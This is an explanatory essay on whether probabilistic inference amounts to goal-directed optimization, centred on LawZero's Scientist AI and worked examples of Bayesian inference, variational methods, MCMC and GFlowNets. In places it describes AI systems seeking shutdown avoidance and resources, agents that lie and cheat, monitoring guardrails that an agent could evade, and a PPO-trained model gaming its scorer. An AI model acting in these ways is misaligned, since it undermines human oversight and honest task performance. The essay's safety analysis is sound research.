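# Is Probabilistic Inference Goal-Directed Optimization?

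## The Scientist AI and the claim that it has no goals

Probabilistic inference means estimating how likely something is given the evidence, as a doctor does when using a test result to update the chance that a patient is ill. Goal-directed optimization means searching for whatever will bring about a wanted outcome, as a chess program searches for a winning move. Since 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has argued that a very capable AI system could be built to do only inference, and that it would lack the goals that make advanced AI dangerous. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in Montréal, calls its design for such a system the Scientist AI. Critics answer that inference is itself a kind of optimization, that the mathematics used for prediction also produces plans, and that a system aiming at accuracy can still have reason to change the world. Who is right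 depends partly on how the terms are defined and partly on how the system arrives at its answers.

### Bayes' rule in words

Inference in this sense starts from a *prior*, the probabilities assigned to competing hypotheses before considering the evidence, and ends with a *posterior*, their probabilities after considering it. To get the posterior, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

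Suppose it rains on 20% of nights. Rain leaves the lawn wet 90% of the time, and on dry nights a sprinkler wets it 10% of the time. This morning the lawn is wet. The probability of rain and a wet lawn is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of no rain and a wet lawn is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The posterior probability of rain is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

The same step works for scientific theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, favour a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of a theory's description, so if two theories fit the data equally well, the shorter one gets far more weight. To answer a question, an ideal Bayesian reasoner averages the answers of all the theories, weighting each by its posterior. If two theories have equal posteriors, and one implies that a chemical will poison a river while the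 other implies that it is harmless, the reasoner puts the probability of poisoning near 50%. A network trained only to fit the data could instead match just the theory that the chemical is harmless, with no loss in its training score. Bayesian methods appeal to safety researchers largely because averaging keeps the harmful possibility in the answer.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly for large questions. The lawn example had two explanations, but a real question requires averaging over exponentially many unstated facts. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose *amortized inference*, which means training a neural network once, with a lot of computation, so that it can answer each later question quickly and approximately.

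Much of the dispute depends on the difference between training such a network and using it. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, called the *loss*. In ordinary use, those numbers don't change, and the network runs a fixed calculation to turn a question into an answer. So training can involve a long search even if the finished network does no searching.

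### Why goals are the worry

Developers usually finish training today's leading AI systems with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes highly rated behaviour more likely. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio says the resulting system behaves as if the rewards were still coming and picks its actions for their effects. Bengio uses words like "seek" and "try" as shorthand for this mechanism, without implying consciousness. Such a system could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a harmful goal, because staying in operation and gaining control over one's surroundings help with almost any goal. A sufficiently capable system set to cure cancer would have reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, even if nobody told it to. Researchers call these *instrumental goals*. Developers first train these systems to imitate human text,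 and Bengio thinks this may make the problem worse because the people who wrote it were pursuing their own goals, including self-preservation.

### The parts of the Scientist AI

LawZero wants a system that can predict what agents will do without being an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fullest account of the design, beginning with the data.

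Most text records what somebody chose to assert. A network that learns to continue such text learns to produce similar assertions, including false and self-serving ones. LawZero proposes to *contextualize* the data first by sorting every record into one of two kinds. A factual observation gives a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the venue and date. Most material is classed as a communication act by default. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, uses Ptolemy as an example. It is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though his claim is false, and a network can learn from that record without adopting the error.

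Whether X is true then becomes a hidden quantity for the system to infer. Whenever the data contain "A wrote X", training must include "X is true" among the candidate explanations of why A wrote it, alongside any others the system generates. If someone flooded the internet with pages declaring that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on those pages would become more likely to say so too. With contextualized data, Fornasiere and colleagues argue, the flood would mainly improve the system's model of the people who write such pages.

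The sorting also separates the question of what people would say about X from the question of whether X is true, which chatbots tend to blur. LawZero wants the public to be able to ask only the second. It is less clear that a network would keep the two separate in fields where nearly all the evidence is hearsay. Bengio and colleagues assume that it would, but say this still needs to be tested empirically. They list the requirements for contextualization but don't give a completed algorithm.

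The *Predictor* is the part that learns from these records. It takes a context and a statement and estimates the posterior probability of the statement given the context. It keeps no memory between queries. For harder questions it can use an *Explainer*, a model that proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to rate. For a mathematical conjecture, the Predictor alone can give something like a hunch. With the Explainer, it can rate the steps of several proof sketches and average over them, and the system can show the user the sketches along with the final estimate.

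Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator, do not require the Explainer to be trustworthy. It may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally. They borrow the idea from the theory of proofs, where a limited but reliable verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover. The safety claim therefore depends almost entirely on the Predictor.

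The *scaffold* around both is ordinary code that calls the Predictor and decides what to release. Its main safety check is the *guardrail*, which uses the Predictor to estimate how probable certain harms are if an answer is released, compared with withholding it. If a given harm has a 1-in-1,000 chance either way, releasing the answer adds no risk of that harm. If releasing it raises the chance to 1 in 100, that harm becomes ten times as likely, and a cautious threshold would make the system return no prediction. The guardrail can vet actions proposed by other AI systems in the same way. So the design does weigh consequences, but in code that people can read and audit, and LawZero aims to keep any such weighing out of the way the Predictor forms its answers.

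### How the claim developed

*AI Scientists* (Bengio, 2023) divides the work between two networks. The first, the AI Scientist, generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability. Bengio wrote, "It has no goal and it does not plan," and compared it to a pure physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. The second, the AI Agent, learns from the AI Scientist how to answer questions. Bengio called it an agent because someone can ask it "how do I achieve this?" and act on the reply.

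By February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had moved both networks inside the Scientist AI and described the whole system as non-agentic by design. They based this on an account of agency with three "pillars", one of which is goal-directedness. LawZero now makes its strongest claim about the Predictor of the 2026 papers, which does the job of the network Bengio originally called the AI Agent. It estimates the probability of an answer given a question and the data. The claim doesn't flatly contradict the earlier label, because Bengio chose that label for how people could use the answers, not for how the network learned to give them.

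The claim has also become more modest. The 2023 essay described systems that "completely avoid the issue of AI alignment", the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues set out *consequence invariance*, the condition that training must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The July 2026 paper offers a theorem that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous Predictor. This bounds one kind of failure and is much easier to examine than the 2023 claim.

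Most of this is still theoretical. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the proposed inference methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for networks far smaller than the leading ones. A year later Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. According to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, a BetaKit news report of September 2026, the two governments are putting in C$300 million for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada, so money is no longer the obvious obstacle. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026.

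LawZero's first product may differ from the system its papers describe. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a tool to attach to existing models, and that a wholly new model may come later. If that tool is a fine-tuned language model, the guarantees in the July 2026 paper will not automatically apply to it, because the paper's Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. Bengio and colleagues treat hybrids that start from one as experiments that could provide comparative evidence.

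### The argument

LawZero's papers make the case at length and in several versions. Its core fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. The danger comes from selecting outputs for their effects on the world.
2. The prior and the data together fix the posterior, so a system that reports the posterior has nothing left to choose.
3. Training can bring a network close to the posterior without selecting it for the effects of its answers.

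Therefore, the trained network is not dangerous in that way.

Premise 1 identifies one source of danger, the one behind shutdown avoidance and resource seeking, and allows for others. Fornasiere and colleagues support it by contrast with gravity, which pulls an apple down in the same way no matter who is under the tree. A simulator built on such laws has no preferences, so prediction without preference is at least possible.

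Premise 2 is the closest of the three to plain mathematics. In the lawn example, the 20%, the 90% and the 10% determine the answer, 69%. A forecaster who reports 85% because they want people to carry umbrellas is giving the wrong answer. In LawZero's notation, the posterior *P*ₙ is the prior *P*₀ conditioned on the dataset *D*ₙ, and no term represents what anyone wants to happen. But the premise takes the prior and the data as given. Somebody has to choose them, and if they did so with an outcome in mind, they could get a slanted posterior even with correct arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and also require both to be neutral.

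The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because no network will reach the exact posterior. A real Predictor will miss it by some margin, and a great many different networks miss it by the same margin. Most of them will make scattered, harmless errors, but some could err in a pattern that happens to serve a harmful end. Premise 2 cannot rule those out, since it describes only the exact posterior. LawZero replies that such harmful patterns are extremely rare among possible networks and that training gets no signal that would lead to them. The definition of a posterior cannot settle whether this reply holds, because the reply is about training.

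### What LawZero leaves out of the claim

The conclusion covers danger that arises inside the Predictor, and LawZero is fairly explicit that it does not cover other dangers, such as misuse. An honest answer about how to make a poison can still help someone make it, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that access will need to be restricted and regulated. For a public version, they suggest barring questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would synthesize LSD.

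The guarantee also does not cover honest error. If the data contain no trace of a drug's rare side effect, a perfectly honest Predictor will give that side effect a low probability and predict that the drug is safe. Bengio and colleagues state the guarantee relative to the posterior, not the truth, and they leave open whether the posterior would reflect the hazards that matter. Their safety argument also concerns harms that require large errors or many wrong answers that fit together, not a disaster that could follow from a single ordinary mistake.

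Someone could also build an agent on top of the Predictor by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent pursuing some goal would do next, and then carries out the answer. The 2025 paper describes this construction. The combined system can pursue the goal without any change to the Predictor. The July 2026 paper also sets aside hostile queries, tampered data and interactions between several Predictors.

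The exclusion of honest error matters most for the guardrail, the product that LawZero plans to build first. A guardrail monitoring another company's agent fails if it underestimates the risk of one harmful action, and sparse data can cause that error without any hidden goal. The agent may also be good at finding actions that the guardrail misjudges, which is why Bengio, Cohen and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

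### Three questions that get run together

People who argue about the Scientist AI are often answering different questions. One is whether inference is optimization. If optimization means any process that searches for, or moves toward, what scores well on some measure, then training the Predictor is optimization. LawZero does not deny this, and the July 2026 paper defines training by an objective to minimize. But this objection alone does not address premise 1, which is about effects on the world.

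Whether inference is goal-directed is a separate question, which depends on whether it produces its outputs *because of* their effects. The lawn calculation optimizes nothing in the world, even if someone reads the answer and buys an umbrella. A trained network is harder to judge, because its loss describes what training rewarded, but may not describe everything the network learned to compute.

Neither answer settles whether an epistemic target, one that scores beliefs by their fit to the evidence or the truth, makes a system safer than a target that scores states of the world. Settling that requires comparing systems people might actually build. The epistemic target could be safer even if the Predictor acquired a faint goal, as long as the alternative acquired stronger ones. It could also fail to be safer when the Predictor has no goals, if most of its users soon built it into agents.

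## How inference is carried out by optimization

Calculating the chance of rain from a wet lawn takes a few multiplications and a division, which doesn't look like a search. But one can also get the same 69% by trying out candidate probabilities, scoring each with a certain formula, and keeping the one with the lowest score. Practitioners do something close to this when a problem has too many hypotheses to add up. So critics who say that inference is optimization have a mathematical basis for the claim. For the Scientist AI, it matters what the formula scores.

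### The posterior as a minimum

Suppose 1% of the people who take a medical test have the disease. The test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and for 9% of those who don't. The probability of being ill and testing positive is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the probability of being well and testing positive is 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient who tests positive is ill is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891), or about 9.2%.

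Suppose someone who has never heard of Bayes' rule must choose a probability of illness, *q*, and faces two penalties. One grows as *q* moves away from the prior of 1%, and the other grows as *q* puts more weight on hypotheses that make a positive result unlikely.

The usual measure for the first penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. To compute KL(*q*, *p*), take the logarithm of *q*(*h*)/*p*(*h*) for each hypothesis *h*, then average these logarithms with the probabilities *q*(*h*) as weights. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The second penalty is the average, with the same weights, of −log *p*(data | *h*), where *p*(data | *h*) is the probability of the data if *h* is true. Adding the two gives

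*F*(*q*) = KL(*q*, prior) − average under *q* of log *p*(data | *h*).

With natural logarithms, the medical test gives these values:

| Probability of illness, *q* | Distance from the prior | Misfit to the result | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the prior) | 0 | 2.385 | 2.385 |
| 9.2% (the posterior) | 0.125 | 2.197 | 2.322 |
| 50% | 1.614 | 1.257 | 2.871 |

Staying at the prior ignores the test result. Jumping to 50% fits the result better but moves too far from the prior. Confusing the test's 90% detection rate with the chance of illness is worse still, with an *F* of about 4.156.

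It is no accident that the posterior has the lowest value. Put the two penalties under one logarithm, and *F* becomes the average under *q* of log [*q*(*h*) / (prior(*h*) × *p*(data | *h*))]. By Bayes' rule, the product in the denominator equals the posterior times *p*(data), the overall probability of the data. Therefore

*F*(*q*) = KL(*q*, posterior) − log *p*(data).

The last term doesn't depend on *q*. Here *p*(data) is 0.0981, and minus its logarithm is 2.322. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when *q* is the posterior, so *F* is lowest there. At 50%, *F* exceeds the minimum by 0.549, which is the KL divergence between that guess and the posterior.

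The economist Arnold Zellner derived Bayes' rule in this way in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem* (1988). He started from the idea that a good rule for processing information should neither lose nor add any, and wrote down a criterion, *F* plus log *p*(data), whose minimum is exactly zero. *Deep Bootstrap for Bayesian Inference* (2022) traces the mathematics to at least 1975, in work by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan. In *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019), Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas draw from it the general view that adopting any exact posterior means accepting the solution of a particular optimization problem over probability distributions.

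"Optimal" here means optimal for this *F*. Zellner pointed out that if someone weights the prior and the data differently, perhaps because one is less reliable, Bayes' rule is no longer the best rule. Knoblauch and colleagues go further and let the user change the measure of misfit, the measure of distance or the set of allowed distributions. Each change can give a different "posterior".

One exchange in the comments printed with Zellner's paper comes close to the present dispute. The statistician José Bernardo proposed treating inference as a decision. The actions are the distributions one could report, and the utility is a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that reporting one's true belief has the best expected score. The posterior is then the report with the highest expected utility. Zellner replied that the 1988 result was about "information processing, not utility-maximizing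 behavior".

Both descriptions lead to 9.2%, so we can't use the arithmetic to decide between them. It seems more important that in both, we choose only the distribution, and the patient's health and the test result stay the same.

Minimizing *F* is inference only when nothing but *q* can vary. A negative result would have had a probability of 0.9019, and the lowest possible *F* would have been 0.103 instead of 2.322. A system that could also choose its data could therefore lower *F* by making sure the test came back negative.

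### Searching when the sum is too large

Computing the posterior directly from Bayes' rule requires *p*(data), which is a sum over every hypothesis. Minimizing *F* avoids that sum, because *F* can be estimated using only the prior, the likelihood and the candidate *q*.

As a slightly larger example, suppose a houseplant has wilted because of dry soil, aphids, or both, and that prior times likelihood is proportional to 1 for dry soil alone, 2 for aphids alone and 5 for both. "Neither" scores zero, because something made the plant wilt. The scores add up to 8, so the posterior probabilities are 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8. This addition is easy with two possible causes, but with 50 there are about a quadrillion combinations, and some kind of approximation is unavoidable.

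*Variational inference* starts from a family of simple distributions and adjusts their settings step by step to lower *F*. *Variational Inference* (2016), a review for statisticians, begins with the *mean-field* version, which treats the unknown quantities as independent. It then describes a version that handles massive datasets by stochastic optimization, which takes many noisy steps that each need little computation. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that standard variational inference finds the best approximation to the posterior available within a given family.

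The best member of a simple family can still be misleading. In the plant example, a mean-field distribution treats dry soil and aphids as independent, so it can give "neither" a probability of zero only by making one of the causes certain. The lowest *F* comes from making aphids certain and giving dry soil a probability of 5/7. "Dry soil alone" then gets a probability of zero, although its true posterior is one in eight. An optimizer that makes no mistakes can therefore drop a hypothesis that exact averaging would keep, because of the limits of the family it searches.

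*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) moves randomly from hypothesis to hypothesis, and the share of steps it spends at each one estimates that hypothesis's probability. For the medical test, suppose the program proposes switching between "ill" and "well" at every step. It always accepts a move from ill to well, because well has the higher score. It accepts a move from well to ill with a probability of 0.009 / 0.0891, or about 10%. In the long run, it spends 9.2% of its steps at "ill". A program that only moved toward higher scores would stay at "well" once it got there. MCMC usually takes small steps, so if two good explanations lie far apart, with bad ones in between, it can take a very long time to get from one to the other.

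Both methods start again for each new question. *Amortized inference*, the approach LawZero favours, does most of the computation in advance. Suppose we simulate 10,000 patients. Of the 100 who are ill, 90 test positive, as do 891 of the 9,900 who are well. We then train a network to take a test result and output a number, penalizing it by the squared difference between that number and the truth (1 for ill, 0 for well). We give the network neither Bayes' rule nor the posterior, but for a positive result, the output with the lowest average penalty is 90/981, which is 9.2% again.

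The same method works for sums with exponentially many terms. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) explains that one can train a network by squared error on sampled terms of the sum, after which a single pass through the network approximates the total for any new input. *Proof Flow* (2024), a study of formal reasoning with language models, describes this as replacing Monte Carlo sampling at the time of each question with computation during training. However, on a question unlike anything in training, the network still returns an answer, and nothing in that single pass moves that answer closer to the posterior.

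### How a GFlowNet works

Sampling whole explanations in proportion to their posterior probability is harder than computing a single number, such as the probability of illness. In Bengio's 2023 essay, the theory-generating network is meant to do this sampling. A group that included Bengio introduced generative flow networks, or *GFlowNets*, in 2021. They do this kind of sampling for objects that a program can build in steps, such as molecules, graphs or sentences.

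A GFlowNet for the wilted plant starts with an empty explanation. It adds either "dry soil" or "aphids", then either stops or adds the other cause and stops. Each partial explanation is a *state*. The network learns a *forward policy*, which gives the probability of each possible next step. The probability of taking a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

Two paths lead to the explanation "both", one adding dry soil first and the other adding aphids first, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the two paths. The number of paths grows rapidly with the number of parts, and a graph with ten connections can be assembled in more than three million orders. GFlowNets therefore also use a *backward policy*, which gives, for each state, the probability of each state it might have come from. Designers can train this policy or fix it in advance. In this example, it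 assigns a probability of one half to each of the two paths to "both".

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, compare the whole arrangement to water flowing through pipes. Eight litres enter at the empty explanation. One litre must leave at "dry soil alone", two at "aphids alone" and five at "both". The five litres arrive half by each route, so 3.5 litres must pass through "dry soil" and 4.5 through "aphids". The correct forward policy follows from these amounts:

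- From the start, add dry soil with probability 7/16 and aphids with probability 9/16.
- From "dry soil", stop with probability 2/7 and add aphids with probability 5/7.
- From "aphids", stop with probability 4/9 and add dry soil with probability 5/9.

The probability of ending at "dry soil alone" is 7/16 × 2/7 = 1/8. For "aphids alone" it is 9/16 × 4/9 = 1/4. The two routes to "both" contribute 5/16 each, for a total of 5/8.

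With only four states one can work this out by hand. For larger problems the network has to find the policy by training, and Whitammer and colleagues proposed the *trajectory balance* loss for this purpose. For a path that ends at an object *x*, the loss is

( log [ *Z* × forward probability of the path / (score of *x* × backward probability of the path) ] )².

Training also adjusts *Z*, which should end up equal to the total of all the scores. Each training step draws a path using the current forward policy, or a more random version of it, computes the loss, and changes the network's weights slightly to reduce it. Training requires a way to score finished objects, but no examples of correct samples.

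Suppose the untrained network makes every choice by tossing a fair coin and, for simplicity, that *Z* is already 8. The path that adds dry soil and stops has a forward probability of 1/4. Multiplying that by *Z* and dividing by the score of 1 gives a ratio of 2, so the loss is about 0.48. On either path to "both", the ratio is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 and the loss is about 0.05. Reducing these losses makes "dry soil alone" less frequent and "both" more frequent, as it should.

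Whitammer and colleagues prove that a network with zero loss on every path samples each object in proportion to its score. If the loss is zero, *Z* times the forward probability of each path equals the score of its object times the backward probability. The backward probabilities of all the paths to one object add up to one, so summing this equation over those paths gives *Z* times the probability of producing the object on one side and its score on the other. If the score is prior times likelihood, the network samples from the posterior.

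With the same scores, ordinary reinforcement learning would favour a policy that always answers "both", because 5 is the highest score, whereas a GFlowNet gives that answer five times in eight. The two methods are still closely related. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) recounts that, with suitable intermediate rewards and a bonus for randomness, a reinforcement learning problem has the GFlowNet's policy as its best solution.

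The proof requires zero loss on *every* path, including those that training rarely visits. Suppose the network starts always adding aphids first. It could then learn *Z* = 4.5 and, after adding aphids, stop with probability 4/9 or add dry soil with probability 5/9. The loss would be zero on both of the paths it still takes, but it would never produce "dry soil alone", and nothing in its training record would show the omission.

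Designers guard against this by making the training paths more random than the policy, but that may not be enough on large problems. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates the problem with a target made of rings. A GFlowNet that explored by taking occasional random steps could draw too many samples from a region it already approximated well and misrepresent other regions of high probability. The quality of the inference therefore depends partly on how well the GFlowNet explores during training.

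### What GFlowNets have done as posterior samplers

The clearest test of the method is a problem whose right answer can be computed. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to networks of dependence between variables, drawn as graphs whose arrows never form a loop. The GFlowNet starts with no arrows and adds one at a time, while a filter rules out any arrow that would close a loop. A graph's score is its prior probability times the probability of the data given that graph. The paper uses an earlier loss, *detailed balance*, which checks individual steps rather than whole paths.

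With five variables there are 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to score them all. For each of 20 random graphs, Deleu and colleagues generated 100 data points, computed the exact posterior and compared it with the trained network's samples. The network's probabilities for features such as "there is an arrow from A to B" correlated strongly with the exact ones. With 20 variables there are too many graphs to list, so they could compare the output only with the true graph and with other methods. The GFlowNet was competitive with those methods.

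Results on real data were more mixed. Deleu and colleagues used measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells and checked the predicted arrows against a graph that biologists had drawn up earlier. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking of the arrows. With 853 observations of undisturbed cells, the GFlowNet scored 0.541, and none of the six other methods scored above 0.548. These low scores probably have more to do with the data and the reference graph, which Deleu and colleagues warn may not be realistic, than with any failure of the sampling.

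A second protein experiment is more informative about approximation. It used 5,400 samples, some from cells that experimenters had disturbed with chemicals. Earlier researchers had computed the exact posterior probabilities of individual arrows for this problem, and these scored 0.816. The GFlowNet scored 0.700, well below exact inference but above the 0.665 of MCMC, an older approximation method. Deleu and colleagues also noted that their method may work less well as datasets grow, which could limit its use on very large collections of text.

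In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on language. They began with a toy problem, getting a model to produce random whole numbers up to 100 with equal probability. The original model strongly favoured some numbers. Training it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, taught it to produce valid numbers but did not remove the bias, because every valid number earned the same amount and changing their relative frequencies would not increase the reward. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

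Hu and colleagues' main idea is that reasoning can be a form of posterior inference. Given a question and its answer, the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes on the way to an answer, serves as the hidden explanation. Its score is the probability that the original language model assigns to the question, the reasoning and the answer together. They trained a copy of the model to produce chains of thought with probability proportional to this score. At test time the copy receives only the question and generates a chain of thought, and the answer follows from it.

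They tested it on sums and differences, with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. Training used 1,000 questions with answers, plus 50 worked demonstrations, all with three or four numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers (longer than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
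| Imitating worked solutions | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |

PPO did badly because its score came from a language model that could not reliably tell good reasoning from bad, and PPO found sequences that scored highly without even using the calculator properly. Hu and colleagues think the GFlowNet resisted this problem because it matches the whole distribution instead of collapsing onto one high-scoring kind of answer. Scoring errors still affect a GFlowNet, though. If a mistake in the scoring had given "both" 50 points instead of 5 in the plant example, a perfect GFlowNet would have produced it 94% of the time.

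On a second task, telling opinions from facts in film reviews, GFlowNet training did better than ordinary supervised training when data were scarce. With 10 labelled examples it reached 71.4% accuracy, against 64.3% for supervised training, but with 50 it reached 87.7% against 89.7%. The largest model in these experiments had six billion parameters. Hu and colleagues say the method improves a model's inference but not its knowledge. If the underlying model has learned something false, the sampler will reproduce explanations based on it.

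Researchers have since applied GFlowNets more widely and worked on how to train them. Tristan Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), sets out the general theory and explains that graphs suit the method well because a program can build them one arrow at a time. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) lists uses that include evolutionary trees, biological sequences and the fine-tuning of language models. *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) reports that GFlowNets often explore a posterior over graphs substantially faster than MCMC, because a trained policy can be reused.

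Training now involves more search. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) describes several projects that use Monte Carlo methods during training to find good objects for the network to learn from. One uses tree search, which game-playing programs use to look ahead through possible moves.

### Inference under different definitions of optimization

All of this is optimization in the broad sense of moving toward what scores well. Several writers on AI have tried to define the word more precisely, and whether inference counts as optimization depends on which definition is used.

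In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky measures optimization by how small a target a process hits. He ranks all possible outcomes by preference and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction, so reaching the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes takes 10 bits.

Consider a doctor who must report a patient's chance of illness as a whole percentage from 0 to 100. If lower *F* is better, the best of the 101 possible reports is 9%, and choosing it takes about 6.7 bits by this measure. If the doctor instead wants to frighten the patient into giving up smoking, and more alarming reports are better, the best report is 100%, and choosing it also takes about 6.7 bits. The measure depends on the ranking used, so it can't distinguish an epistemic target from a world target.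 Yudkowsky adds that talk of optimization is worthwhile only if no better description makes it unnecessary, and the formula is a better description of exact Bayesian arithmetic.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of end points, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the final answer is the same, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference.

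Some kinds of inference pass this test and others fail. Training a GFlowNet passes, because if someone scrambles some of the weights partway through, further training will usually repair them. MCMC also passes, because its long-run frequencies are still correct if someone moves the program to a different hypothesis. The medical calculation fails, because a doctor who writes 0.5 instead of 0.9 halfway through gets a wrong answer. A trained network making a single forward pass fails for the same reason. Flint lists a network that recognizes faces this way among AI systems that are not optimizing systems.

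So whether inference is goal-directed optimization can depend on how a system computes the posterior, even if the result is the same. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning may notice an error and fix it, which brings it closer to Flint's definition than a model that answers in one pass.

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski distinguishes two processes that are both called "optimization". *Selection* tries out candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps a good one, and only the final choice matters. *Control* gets one attempt, and every action along the way counts. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly several routes and then pick the best.

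Variational inference and network training are both forms of selection, in which a bad intermediate guess only wastes computing time. A GFlowNet building a single graph looks more like control, since each arrow limits which arrows can follow and the network doesn't go back to undo one. But it is still searching through possible explanations, so a wrong step yields a poor hypothesis rather than a physical error like the missile turning the wrong way.

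Each kind of optimization can also contain the other. A chess program controls a real game by searching through imagined ones, and Demski compares the difference in such cases to that between a map and the territory. A clever search also contains some control, because it has to decide what to evaluate next with limited computing time. Demski admits to being somewhat confused about where the boundary lies. Still, under this distinction, inference would become control of the world only if its outputs acted on the world and feedback from the results guided the next outputs.

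### Where the optimizing happens

Critics who say the Scientist AI contains an optimizer could mean its training algorithm, a search that runs when someone asks a question, or a search the network has learned to carry out internally.

The training algorithm is certainly an optimizer, as LawZero accepts, but it stops when training stops.

Whether the system searches when it is asked a question depends on its design. The Predictor can answer without searching, but when the Explainer proposes several lines of reasoning and the Predictor rates them, the system is searching among alternatives. Amortized inference doesn't remove the incentive to search. *Proof Flow* points out that it reduces the computation each additional proof attempt needs, so a system can examine more of them in the same time. What the search optimizes depends on how the surrounding code uses the results. Averaging over explanations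 by their posterior weight continues the inference, but if the code kept the explanation that users find most persuasive, the search would be optimizing for persuasiveness.

The hardest kind of search to rule out is one the network has learned. Whitammer and colleagues write that a GFlowNet meets its computational demands through learning, "not through search at generation time". That is true of the procedure they designed, but it doesn't show what calculation the trained weights perform. Determining whether that calculation could include a search with its own aim requires separate evidence.

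Inference is therefore optimization in two respects. The posterior minimizes *F*, however it is computed, and the practical methods for large problems approach it by repeated trial and correction, either in advance or when a question is asked. These methods adjust a distribution over hypotheses, or the weights of a network that represents one, while the prior, the data and the facts about the patient stay fixed. Bengio and colleagues try to preserve this in the Predictor's training by requiring that future outcomes enter the objective only as things to predict under a fixed posterior.

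They need to state it as a requirement because the algorithms don't supply it. Trajectory balance works with any positive score. One of the first uses of GFlowNets was to design molecules, with each molecule scored by how strongly it was likely to bind to a chosen protein. The states, policies and loss were of the same kind as in the wilted-plant example, but the score measured how useful a molecule would be and involved no evidence.

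## When the same mathematics chooses actions

An inference algorithm can be used to design molecules because inference and planning are closely related. We can restate a planning problem as an inference problem by supposing that things went well and working out which actions probably came before. Bayes' rule then gives a way of choosing actions. A system that excels at inference would therefore have much of what it needs for planning, so calling the Scientist AI an inference system would not tell us whether it is safe.

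### Planning as inference

Suppose Ana has three ways of getting to the airport. The train has a 90% chance of getting her there in time for her flight, the bus 50% and hitchhiking 10%. We know nothing about her habits, so we give each option a prior of one third. Then we hear that she caught her flight. Multiplying each prior by the chance of success and rescaling so the results sum to 1 gives 0.60 for the train, 0.33 for the bus and 0.07 for hitchhiking.

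This calculation infers how Ana made a past trip, but it works just as well before she leaves home. We can *suppose* that she will catch her flight, get the same three probabilities, and have her use them to choose her transport at random. She will then catch the flight 71% of the time, compared with 50% if she gave each option an equal chance. If we suppose instead that she travels the same way five times and catches all five flights, the probability is about 95% for the train, 5% for the bus and almost nothing for hitchhiking. Choosing with these probabilities gets her to a flight on time 88% of the time, close to the 90% she would get by always taking the train.

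Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the general version. Reinforcement learning grades each action in each situation with a number, the *reward*. Levine adds an imaginary yes-or-no event to every step, meaning "this step was optimal", and sets its probability to exp(reward). Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, which is easy to arrange by subtracting a constant from all of them. We then assume that the event happened at every step and infer the actions. The probability of a whole course of events becomes proportional to

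(its probability before we assumed success) × exp(total reward).

For Ana, each option's reward is the logarithm of its chance of success: −0.105 for the train, −0.693 for the bus and −2.303 for hitchhiking. Assuming five successes has the same effect as multiplying these rewards by five.

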